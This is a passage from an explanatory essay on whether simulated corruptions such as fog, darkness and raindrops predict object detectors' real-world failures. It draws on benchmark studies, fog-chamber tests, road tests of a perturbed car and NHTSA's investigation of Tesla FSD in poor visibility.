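(ρ*sr* − ρ*sc* × ρ*rc*) / √((1 − ρ*sc*²)(1 − ρ*rc*²))

where ρ*sr* is the correlation between *s* and *r*, and so on. For the average of all corruptions, ρ*sr* is 0.759. If the clean score had a correlation of 0.6 with both of the others, the partial correlation would be 0.62, and the synthetic test would be well worth running. If both were 0.85, the partial correlation would be only 0.13, and the synthetic test would add almost nothing.

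Agnihotri and colleagues don't make this correction, so either could be true. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* reports a strong correlation between clean and corrupted scores, so the second possibility is a serious one. Averaging scores over 15 corruptions may make the problem worse, because the effects specific to each corruption cancel out, leaving what the scores have in common, including the model's general quality.

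In an earlier study, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori and colleagues (2020) found that image classifiers' robustness to synthetic changes was "at most weakly predictive" of their robustness to changes that arise naturally between sets of photographs. They measured robustness by how far a model's accuracy on the changed pictures exceeded what its ordinary accuracy would suggest. Training on more diverse data was the only method in their experiments that improved robustness to several natural changes.

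The two studies don't flatly contradict each other, because Taori and colleagues studied classifiers, and their natural changes were mostly differences between collections of photographs, not weather. But their result makes it more likely that some of the 0.759 comes from good models being good at everything.

### What the detector benchmark adds

DetecBench, the detector part of *SemSegBench & DetecBench*, tested 61 detectors only on synthetic corruptions, which the paper states as a limitation. Its results therefore can't show whether detectors' failures in simulated weather match their failures in real weather. The paper lists among its contributions the finding that synthetic corruptions can serve as a proxy for real shifts, but that finding comes from the segmentation models.

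DetecBench tested its detectors on the 15 common corruptions and on a more elaborate set of simulations that uses the distances in the scene. The detectors' average performance on the two sets was very strongly correlated. The paper therefore suggests that researchers who only want to compare detectors can skip the distance-based set, which takes much more computing.

This advice is sensible for comparing averages but risky for the harbour. The distance-based set contained two kinds of motion blur and the fog in which all the detectors failed almost completely. A buyer who skipped that set would still know roughly which detector has the higher average, but wouldn't learn about the failures in fog. The paper makes an exception for anyone working on those conditions.

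### Simulated darkness and real darkness

Premakumara, Jalaian and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Object Detection Robustness*, tested four detectors on simulated and real darkness. They simulated darkness by applying a brightness factor of 0.2 to COCO pictures, which dims every pixel to about a fifth of its original value. For real darkness they used ExDark, which contains photographs taken in poor light. The table gives the rounded mAP.

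| Detector | COCO, unchanged | COCO, darkened | ExDark |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR with ResNet-101 | 74 | 69 | 52 |
| YOLOv4 | 71 | 68 | 49 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 65 | 61 | 32 |
| DETR with ResNet-50 | 62 | 59 | 48 |

Simulated darkness lowered the four detectors' scores by 3 to 5 points, while their scores on real dark photographs were 14 to 32 points lower than on COCO. A tester who had only the simulated results might have approved all four for use at night.

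Darkness doesn't account for the whole gap, because the ExDark photographs also show different scenes and objects. Still, the simulation leaves out most of what makes detection difficult at night. Dimming a daylight picture adds no noise or motion blur, and a network can largely undo the dimming by scaling the pixel values back up.

The detectors rank in the same order on the darkened pictures as on the unchanged ones, so the simulated test added nothing to the clean score for choosing a detector. YOLOv4-tiny scored higher than DETR with ResNet-50 on both sets, but DETR did far better on the real photographs. Four detectors are too few for a general conclusion.

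Premakumara and colleagues then retrained the detectors with darkened pictures in the training set. With 70% of the pictures darkened, YOLOv4-tiny's score on ExDark rose from 32 to 57, and the score of DETR with ResNet-101 rose from 52 to 76. These are large gains for such a crude simulation. However, the scores given for training with no darkened pictures are identical to those of the original detectors, so the baseline detectors may not have had any extra training. Retraining them on the same number of undarkened pictures would show how much of the gain came from the darkening.

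### Fog in a chamber

Researchers can make real fog indoors instead of waiting for the weather. *Analysis of Thermal Imaging Performance under Extreme Foggy Conditions* describes the PAVIN platform, where the French research institute Cerema does this. The platform is 30 m long, part tunnel and part greenhouse, and its operators can set the visibility anywhere from 10 m to 1 km. They can also put pedestrians, vehicles and road signs inside, so the same scene can appear in clear air and in fog.

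*Qualification of the PAVIN Fog and Rain Platform and Its Digital Twin* compares a pedestrian detector's performance in simulated fog with its performance in fog made in the chamber. The simulation adds fog to clear-air frames from the chamber, using a model based on the standard haze equation. The comparison uses medium fog and measures performance by AUC, the area under a performance curve.

The detector scored 6.2% to 13.1% lower in simulated fog than in chamber fog, depending on the configuration and on whether the pedestrians carried accessories. If it scored 0.80 in chamber fog, for example, it would score between about 0.70 and 0.75 in simulated fog.

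This is the best evidence here on the size of the loss, because the place and the camera stay the same. It is fairly encouraging, since the simulation was somewhat too harsh, which is safer than being too lenient. But the tester can't correct for this by adding 10% to every simulated score, because the error depends on what the detector is looking for. The gap was smallest for pedestrians without accessories and largest for those with them.

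Part of the gap may come from the haze equation. In *SWEET*, Ben-Daoued, Duthon and Bernardin (2023) compared simple fog models with ray tracing, which follows the paths of light through the fog. They regard ray tracing as the most realistic method. They found that the contrast differed between the two and warn that this can strongly affect programs that detect obstacles. Both methods are simulations, so only measurements in real fog can show which is more accurate.

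A chamber 30 m long is too short for a boat 500 m away, but a scale model might stand in for the boat. In the haze equation, transmission depends only on the distance divided by the visibility. When visibility is 1 km, 22% of the light from a boat at 500 m gets through, the same fraction as from an object at 15 m when visibility is 30 m. At 15 m, a model 15 cm long would therefore look as large and as faded as a 5 m boat at 500 m. The model would have no waves or open sky around it, so the harbour would still need some pictures taken in real fog.

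### Fog on real roads

Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, measured the colour of real fog in over 2,000 daytime photographs from two datasets, Seeing Through Fog (STF) and ACDC, and found almost no tint. The average values for red, green and blue were 0.637, 0.637 and 0.638 in STF, and 0.854, 0.853 and 0.885 in ACDC. Some earlier simulations gave fog a blue or green cast because they took its colour from a clear sky.

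For the harbour, the difference in fog brightness between the two sets matters more than the tint. An object seen against deep fog differs from its background by *t* × (its own brightness − the fog's brightness), where *t* is the transmission. At a transmission of 0.22, a light grey hull with a brightness of 0.65 would differ from the paler fog by 0.045 and from the darker fog by only 0.003. The boat would be faint in the paler fog and practically invisible in the darker fog, even at the same visibility. Some of the difference between the sets may come from how the cameras set their exposure, but the detector has to work with whatever the camera records.

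Mohamed and Huang built Clear2Fog, a simulator that uses neutral fog colours. It estimates distances from single images so that it can add fog to the sky and distant buildings too. In 440 comparisons, people preferred its pictures to those of an established method 93% of the time. This shows that the fog looks right to people, but the results for snow and frost suggest that this is weak evidence of how detectors will behave.

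They also trained detectors on simulated fog, using up to 270,000 foggy versions of street images from the Waymo Open Dataset, and then on real fog from STF. With the usual settings for the second step, these detectors did worse than detectors trained only on the real fog. Raising the learning rate tenfold, so that the real images changed the network more, made them better than those detectors by at most 1.2 points of mAP.

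The real fog set had only 1,140 pictures, about 800 of them for training. If simulated fog were nearly as good as real fog, one might expect 270,000 pictures of it to help far more than that. The comparison isn't quite fair to the simulation, because the Waymo and STF pictures also come from different parts of the world. The gain is also uncertain, since it rests on about 170 test pictures and one training run per setting.

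Simulating small physical details can still improve detection in real fog. *SynFog* (2024) describes a network, trained on simulated fog, that removes fog from pictures before they are passed to a detector. Adding camera sensor noise to the simulation raised the detection score slightly on two sets of real foggy photographs, from 69.5% to 71.5% on one and from 54.7% to 55.5% on the other.

### The same car in simulated and real dirt

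In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) altered the live sensor data of a moving car. They drove a Volkswagen Passat at 20 km/h along a public street with parked cars and no lane markings. They tested a steering network modelled on DAVE-2 and a system that used lidar to find obstacles and plan a path around them, but no camera-based detector.

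They first applied 72 perturbations to recorded data and measured how much the output changed. They then checked which perturbations the car's computer could apply fast enough, and tested those on the road. Adding fog to the camera images took about 290 milliseconds per image, well over the 33-millisecond limit, so they did not test it on the road.

Error on the recordings only moderately predicted the failure rate on the road. For the camera system, the rank correlation between the two was 0.56, and none of the five worst cases on the recordings were among the five worst on the road. On the recordings, simulated raindrops caused more than twice the average error of JPEG compression. Yet the car completed its route with the strongest raindrops and steered too sharply to continue at the three strongest levels of compression.

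The lidar system is closer to a detector, because it marks objects. With random impulse noise, it lost at most about 5% of its detections on the recordings, but the car failed at all three strengths on the road. The researchers saw parked vehicles vanish and reappear from one moment to the next, which hardly changes an average over many frames. Even a simulation that reproduces the weather well can therefore mislead if the tester scores the system on still images.

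Lambertenghi and colleagues also drove the camera system in real bad conditions, three times in each. They don't match these drives with the simulated ones, but putting them side by side gives a rare comparison on the same car:

| Condition | Simulated on the live camera | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Raindrops | Completed the route at the strongest level | Failed all three drives, after 35% to 61% of the route |
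| Low sun or glare | Steered too little and failed at the three strongest levels | Collided in all three drives |
| Splatter or mud | Steered too erratically to set off at the two strongest levels | Failed all three drives, after 43% to 60% of the route |
| Wet road | Not simulated | Failed two of three drives |

Judging by the simulated test, the car could handle raindrops, but real raindrops stopped it every time. Glare and dirt made the car fail in both simulated and real conditions, though in different ways. The simulations did not include a wet road, so they could not reveal the car's failure on one. The car also completed its route under the strongest Gaussian noise, so passing that test did not show that it could handle real raindrops, glare or dirt.

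However, the simulated drives started 70 m further along the street than the real ones. Two of the three collisions in the sun happened about 60 m into the 450 m route (at 13% and 14%), on a stretch the simulated drives skipped. The failures in raindrops and mud came well after that stretch, so the different start doesn't explain them.

### Training that helps and tests that don't predict

Lambertenghi and colleagues retrained the steering network with a perturbed copy of every training picture. On a real car, the retrained network completed all 12 drives in raindrops, sun and mud and on the wet road, while the original network had completed one of 12. However, the result comes from one street, the same one shown in the training pictures.

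The retrained network was also steadier in normal conditions, so some of the improvement may be due to extra training in general.

Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that varied perturbations can help even when they don't closely match real effects, so the success doesn't prove that the simulations are realistic. The raindrop results support this. Testing with even the strongest simulated drops did not reveal that real ones would stop the car, but including simulated drops in a varied training mixture may still have helped it to get through.

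## How do the designer's assumptions get into the test, and how can they be exposed?

The Volkswagen completed its route with simulated raindrops and then failed with real ones. The simulated test had only shown that the car could handle one designer's idea of raindrops. Every context-specific test contains its designer's assumptions, because somebody has to choose the conditions, write the formulas and set the strengths.

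A gap in a test is hardest to notice when nobody has listed the missing condition. Suppose moisture condenses inside the housing of the harbour's camera on cold mornings and blurs the picture. The test list covers salt and drops on the outside of the lens, but nobody thought of moisture inside. The results have no blank row to show that condensation was left out, so the detector can pass every test and still fail every cold morning.

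### Haze that is too simple

The standard haze equation treats fog as equally thick everywhere. At a visibility of 1 km, 22% of the light from a boat 500 m away gets through. The same amount of fog could instead lie in a single bank between 200 and 300 m from the camera, with clear air on either side.

| Distance of the boat | Transmission in even fog | Transmission with the fog bank |
|---|---|---|
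| 200 m | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| 300 m | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| 500 m | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Uniform fog is right for the farthest boat, but too harsh at 200 m and too mild at 300 m. Treating everything as equally far away is even cruder.

Most simulations also make the haze grey. The harbour's camera faces west, where fog in front of a setting sun can turn orange. If an orange lifeboat has a blue value of 0.10 and the transmission is 0.22, the lifeboat differs by 0.15 in blue from grey fog with a blue value of 0.80. It differs by only 0.07 from orange fog with a blue value of 0.40.

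A designer has to simplify, but can write down each simplification and whether it probably makes the test easier or harder. Anyone who uses the score then knows in which direction it may be wrong.

### Where the range stops

Designers tend not to test conditions where they expect no trouble. The harbour's fog test covers only visibility of 2 km or less, apparently on the assumption that thinner haze is harmless. The weather record shows 390 hours a year with visibility between 2 and 4 km, more than the 340 hours with visibility below 2 km.

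Thin haze can also cause failures. A classifier mistook a truck for an automobile at a haze level of 7%.

To check the range, the tester can add one strength beyond each end. If the score is still changing there, the range was too short.

### One condition at a time

Multiplying the results of separate tests to predict how a detector will perform under combined conditions assumes that the conditions don't interact, and can overestimate performance. The largest RT-DETR ship detector kept only 68% of its score with both droplets and reduced contrast, while multiplying its results for each alone predicts 93%.

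Testing the pair removes that assumption but leaves a smaller one, that applying one effect after the other in software matches how they combine in a real camera. NRTK's *Validation and Trust* (2026), which describes what the toolkit's makers have and haven't checked, warns about this. For example, sensor noise and atmospheric blur interact differently in a real camera than when a program adds blur and then noise to a finished picture.

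### When only the picture changes

Simulated fog leaves the people and boats as they were on the clear day. In real fog, a skipper slows down, switches on the lights and perhaps puts up a hood. In snow, pedestrians wear thick coats and drivers leave longer gaps. In the causal model that Drenkow and colleagues use, weather and light therefore affect which objects are in a scene as well as how they look. A test that omits these changes can underestimate the detector, since lights make a boat easier to find, or overestimate it, since an umbrella can hide a person's head and shoulders.

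Adding fog to a finished photograph also leaves out the camera's response to the fog. Suppose fog raises the average brightness of the picture from 0.45 to 0.72, and the camera shortens its exposure to bring the average back to 0.45. Every difference in brightness is then multiplied by 0.45/0.72 = 0.625, so a boat that differed from the fog by 0.045 now differs by 0.028. The shorter exposure also reduces motion blur.

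### Training on the test

A test can become uninformative even if its simulated fog is realistic. Suppose the developers learn that the harbour tests with grey fog of brightness 0.80 and add that fog to their training pictures. The detector's score in simulated fog rises. It may have learned to find faint boats or to undo the tester's formula.

When the formula uses uniform fog with a brightness of 0.80 and a transmission of 0.22, the fog adds 0.78 × 0.80 = 0.624 to every pixel. Subtracting 0.624 and dividing by 0.22 therefore restores the clear picture. If the real fog has a brightness of 0.64, the same correction makes every pixel 0.57 too dark and turns most of the picture black. A network would probably learn a less exact correction, but its score in the familiar fog could be just as misleading.

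Training on simulated fog can still be a good idea. Varied perturbations in training helped the Volkswagen in real rain, sun and mud. But the developers then need to test the detector on fog from a different source to find out whether the training worked.

The review by Drenkow and colleagues includes studies that tested models on the same corruptions used to train them. This defeats the purpose of such tests, which the reviewers define as studying conditions so rare that a network has probably not been able to adapt to them in training. The temptation to do this remains, since *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes training on altered pictures as a dominant way to improve robustness, and NRTK's makers recommend the toolkit both for altering training pictures and for comparing models.

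### Corruptions unlike the familiar ones

Researchers often try to keep a test fair by removing the exact test corruptions from the training pictures. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) found in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that this may not be enough. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with various simple changes to the pictures, then tested them on motion blur, which none of the training included. Classifiers trained on overlaid geometric changes, such as shifted copies of a picture, did much better than an ordinary one, while colour changes didn't help. Overlaid shifted copies look much like motion blur, so these classifiers had in effect been trained on the test corruption.

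To measure such similarity, Mintun and colleagues ran 100 pictures through an ordinary classifier before and after each change and recorded the average shift in the numbers in the network's last hidden layer. Two changes count as similar if they shift these numbers in a similar way. To compare a whole training mixture with a test corruption, they took 100,000 samples from the mixture and used only the one closest to the corruption.

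They used the closest sample because a few similar examples can be enough. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until the mixture contained almost no impulse noise.

They then compared 512 training mixtures. For 12 of the 15 common corruptions, a mixture's distance from the corruption predicted the error well, with a rank correlation above 0.6. But the harbour couldn't rely on this measure for fog, because distance from fog did not predict the error for AutoAugment, one of the published training methods they examined.

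If training helps mainly with similar corruptions, it should help less with unfamiliar ones. To test this, Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like the common ones, including checkerboards, sparkles and wave patterns. They set the strengths so that an ordinary classifier had about the same error rate on the old and new sets. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet pictures each classifier misclassified. Patch Gaussian training adds Gaussian noise to square patches of a picture.

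| Training | Error on the common corruptions | Error on the new corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 |

On the common corruptions, AugMix and Patch Gaussian each do about 9 points better than ordinary training. On the new corruptions, AugMix's advantage falls to 5.3 points and Patch Gaussian's to 1.1. Someone who compared them only on the common corruptions would have had no reason to prefer AugMix.

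Mintun and colleagues also tested five robust classifiers that don't rely mainly on altered training pictures. Three of them did better on the new corruptions than on the old ones, so the new set isn't simply harder.

The size of the drop also depends on which corruptions are in the new set. Without two of the ten, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have been almost level with ordinary training. Checkerboards, like Gaussian noise, are not a condition found in the harbour, so the study shows how far training carries over to unfamiliar changes, not how these classifiers would cope with real weather.

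### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Mintun and colleagues suggest that glare might defeat a driving system even if it handles the common corruptions. Glare is now part of an investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, which opened an engineering analysis (EA26002) of Tesla's driver-assistance system Full Self-Driving (FSD) on 18 March 2026. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

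FSD relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added a function meant to detect when the cameras' view was too poor and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this function either didn't detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. NHTSA also found crashes in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. These concerns are based on incident data, and NHTSA has not yet decided whether the vehicles have a defect.

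Tesla began to develop an update to the warning function on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, so it probably wouldn't have changed the other six. In the document that closed the first phase of the investigation, NHTSA also notes Tesla's claim, on an earnings call in April 2025, that a technique called "direct photon-counting" eliminates the loss of performance in glare.

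Tesla states on its website that a driver must actively supervise FSD. It has also posted that the system "can drive in whiteout conditions". In a letter of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Tesla whether that claim and similar ones are accurate.

The same letter lists much of what an outsider would want to know about a visibility test. NHTSA asks for:

- every test, simulation and study related to the alleged defect
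- the number of fog, glare and dust examples in the training, validation and test data
- the greatest distance at which the system detects objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare
- the conditions that the system can't recognise

NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the visibility warning from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. Tests with altered pictures can't answer that question, because they don't measure whether a driver notices the warning. They also leave out the car's ability to improve visibility. The letter counts only conditions that the vehicle can't clear, and notes that wipers can deal with ordinary rain and headlights with darkness.

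Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company until 23 September for eight of them, including the test records. Electrek (2026) describes an engineering analysis as the last step before NHTSA closes a case or pushes for a recall. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as still under way.

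The public record does not show which tests Tesla ran. At least one of Tesla's earlier answers is entirely confidential, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Tesla's engineers left glare out of their tests, simulated it too mildly, or found the problem and misjudged how serious it was.

### Keeping real pictures back

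The most direct way to expose a wrong assumption is to record real pictures at the site and keep them from the developers. At the harbour, the camera can start recording a year before anyone chooses a detector. Its pictures will reflect how uneven the fog actually is, how skippers behave in it, and how the camera sets its own exposure, rather than the designer's assumptions about them.

Rare conditions yield few pictures, though. Visibility at the harbour is between 250 and 500 m for 45 hours a year. If a boat passes every two hours, about 22 boats a year pass in such fog. Even if the detector finds all 22, it could miss up to about 13% of boats in these conditions (the upper limit with 95% confidence).

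The same 22 boats can still show that a simulation is wrong. Suppose the simulated test predicts that the detector will find 60% of them, but the detector finds only eight. If the prediction were right, the detector would find eight or fewer only about 2% of the time. A year of pictures may therefore be enough to reject the simulation, even though it isn't enough to approve the detector.

The pictures lose this value once developers use them to adjust the detector, so the harbour should save some for a final test.

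### Incident records and outsiders' lists

Incident records can reveal conditions that a test's designer never imagined. NHTSA's investigation started with four reported crashes in poor visibility and had identified nine by March 2026. Anyone listing test conditions for a camera-based car can now include glare and dust based on that record.

Such records are incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labels had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. Senator Markey's office wrote in a letter about Tesla's crash data that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it. The records also don't include the many drives in glare that ended safely. They are useful for choosing test conditions, but they don't show how often a system fails under those conditions.

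A new harbour system has no past incidents of its own, so the tester has to ask other people what could go wrong, such as the pilot, the fishermen and whoever cleans the camera. They should write their list before they see the development team's, because people who read a list first tend to think along the same lines. The CV-HAZOP checklist is another useful source.

Comparing two independent lists also gives an estimate of how many hazards both missed. Suppose the team names 20 hazards, the outsiders name 15, and ten are on both lists. The outsiders named half of the team's hazards. If they also named half of all hazards, the total is 30. The two lists together contain 25, so about five are still missing. The real number is probably higher, because some hazards are easy for everybody to overlook. The estimate shows whether to keep looking, but not which hazards are missing.

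### Hidden perturbations and random noise

A tester can also keep some simulated conditions secret. Mintun and colleagues recommend splitting types of corruption the way ordinary data is split, with some for training, some for tuning the model, and a separate set for the final test. The hidden types have to be unlike the rest. The extra corruptions that come with ImageNet-C for tuning are too similar to the main 15 to serve this purpose.

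For the harbour, someone outside the development team could prepare a fog bank, orange haze and condensation, and keep them hidden from the developers. If the detector scores 75 in the known fog and 58 in the hidden fog, it may have adapted to the known fog, or the hidden fog may just be harder. To tell which, the tester can first adjust the strengths of the two fogs until a detector trained only on clear pictures scores the same in both, a step borrowed from Mintun and colleagues. The developers can also learn something about the hidden conditions from each reported score, so the tester should report results rarely.

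Hidden perturbations can reveal when a detector has been trained to the test, as well as some kinds of simplification. But they are still simulations, so they can share their designer's assumptions. For example, a designer who believes that fog is always grey will only include grey fog in the hidden test.

Testing with random noise doesn't depend on anyone's list of site conditions, so omissions from the list don't affect it. If a detector's noise score drops sharply after it trains on simulated fog, the training may have improved its performance in fog but made it less robust in general. But the noise test is of little use once the developers have trained on noise, and it can't show that a condition such as condensation is missing from the list.

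### What a toolkit's makers have checked

A tester who uses ready-made software also adopts its makers' assumptions, so it helps if the makers publish what they have checked. In *Validation and Trust*, last updated in February 2026, NRTK's makers list the correctness of their code and the reproducibility of its output as verified. They list operational realism, comparison with real-world data and independent validation as in progress.

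Software can calculate its haze formula correctly and still produce images that don't affect a detector the way real haze does.

The makers consider the toolkit suitable for early screening and for comparing models. They say it is not intended to replace operational testing, and they advise against using it as the only validation, for regulatory certification, or for precise predictions of real-world performance. They tell users to add data from the real task when making a final decision to deploy a detector, and for any safety-critical system.

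This is unusually frank, and it shows the harbour clearly what is still missing. It helps less in judging a particular effect, such as water droplets. The makers' evidence on droplets comes from maritime and aerial pictures that aren't public, so the harbour can't compare them with pictures taken through its own wet lens.

### Real test sets also reflect choices

A defender of simulation can reply that real pictures depend on assumptions too. Researchers used the ACDC collection of photographs to check synthetic corruptions, but somebody chose where and when to take those photographs and which to keep. A crew may stay at home in the worst storms, or throw away pictures in which nothing is visible.

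Labels are a particular problem because they can leave out objects that people can't see in the images. Suppose 50 boats pass the harbour camera in fog, and people can find and label only 30 of them in the pictures. The detector finds 27 of those 30 and none of the other 20. Its recall is 90% when measured against the labels, but 54% when measured against all 50 boats.

The reply is correct, but it doesn't make the two kinds of test equal. A collector's choices affect which fog gets into the test set, while a simulator's designer also decides how fog looks. If the designer wrongly believes fog is always even, all the simulated fog will be even, but a collector with the same belief will still photograph fog banks.

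The harbour can also check or remove many of the collector's choices. It can record at fixed times all year, whatever the weather, and compare the visibility in its pictures with the weather record to see whether thick fog is under-represented. Radar can locate boats that people can't see in the pictures, and would have revealed the 20 missing boats in the example. Radar can also miss a small wooden hull, but fog affects radar much less than it affects a camera, so the two are unlikely to miss all the same boats.
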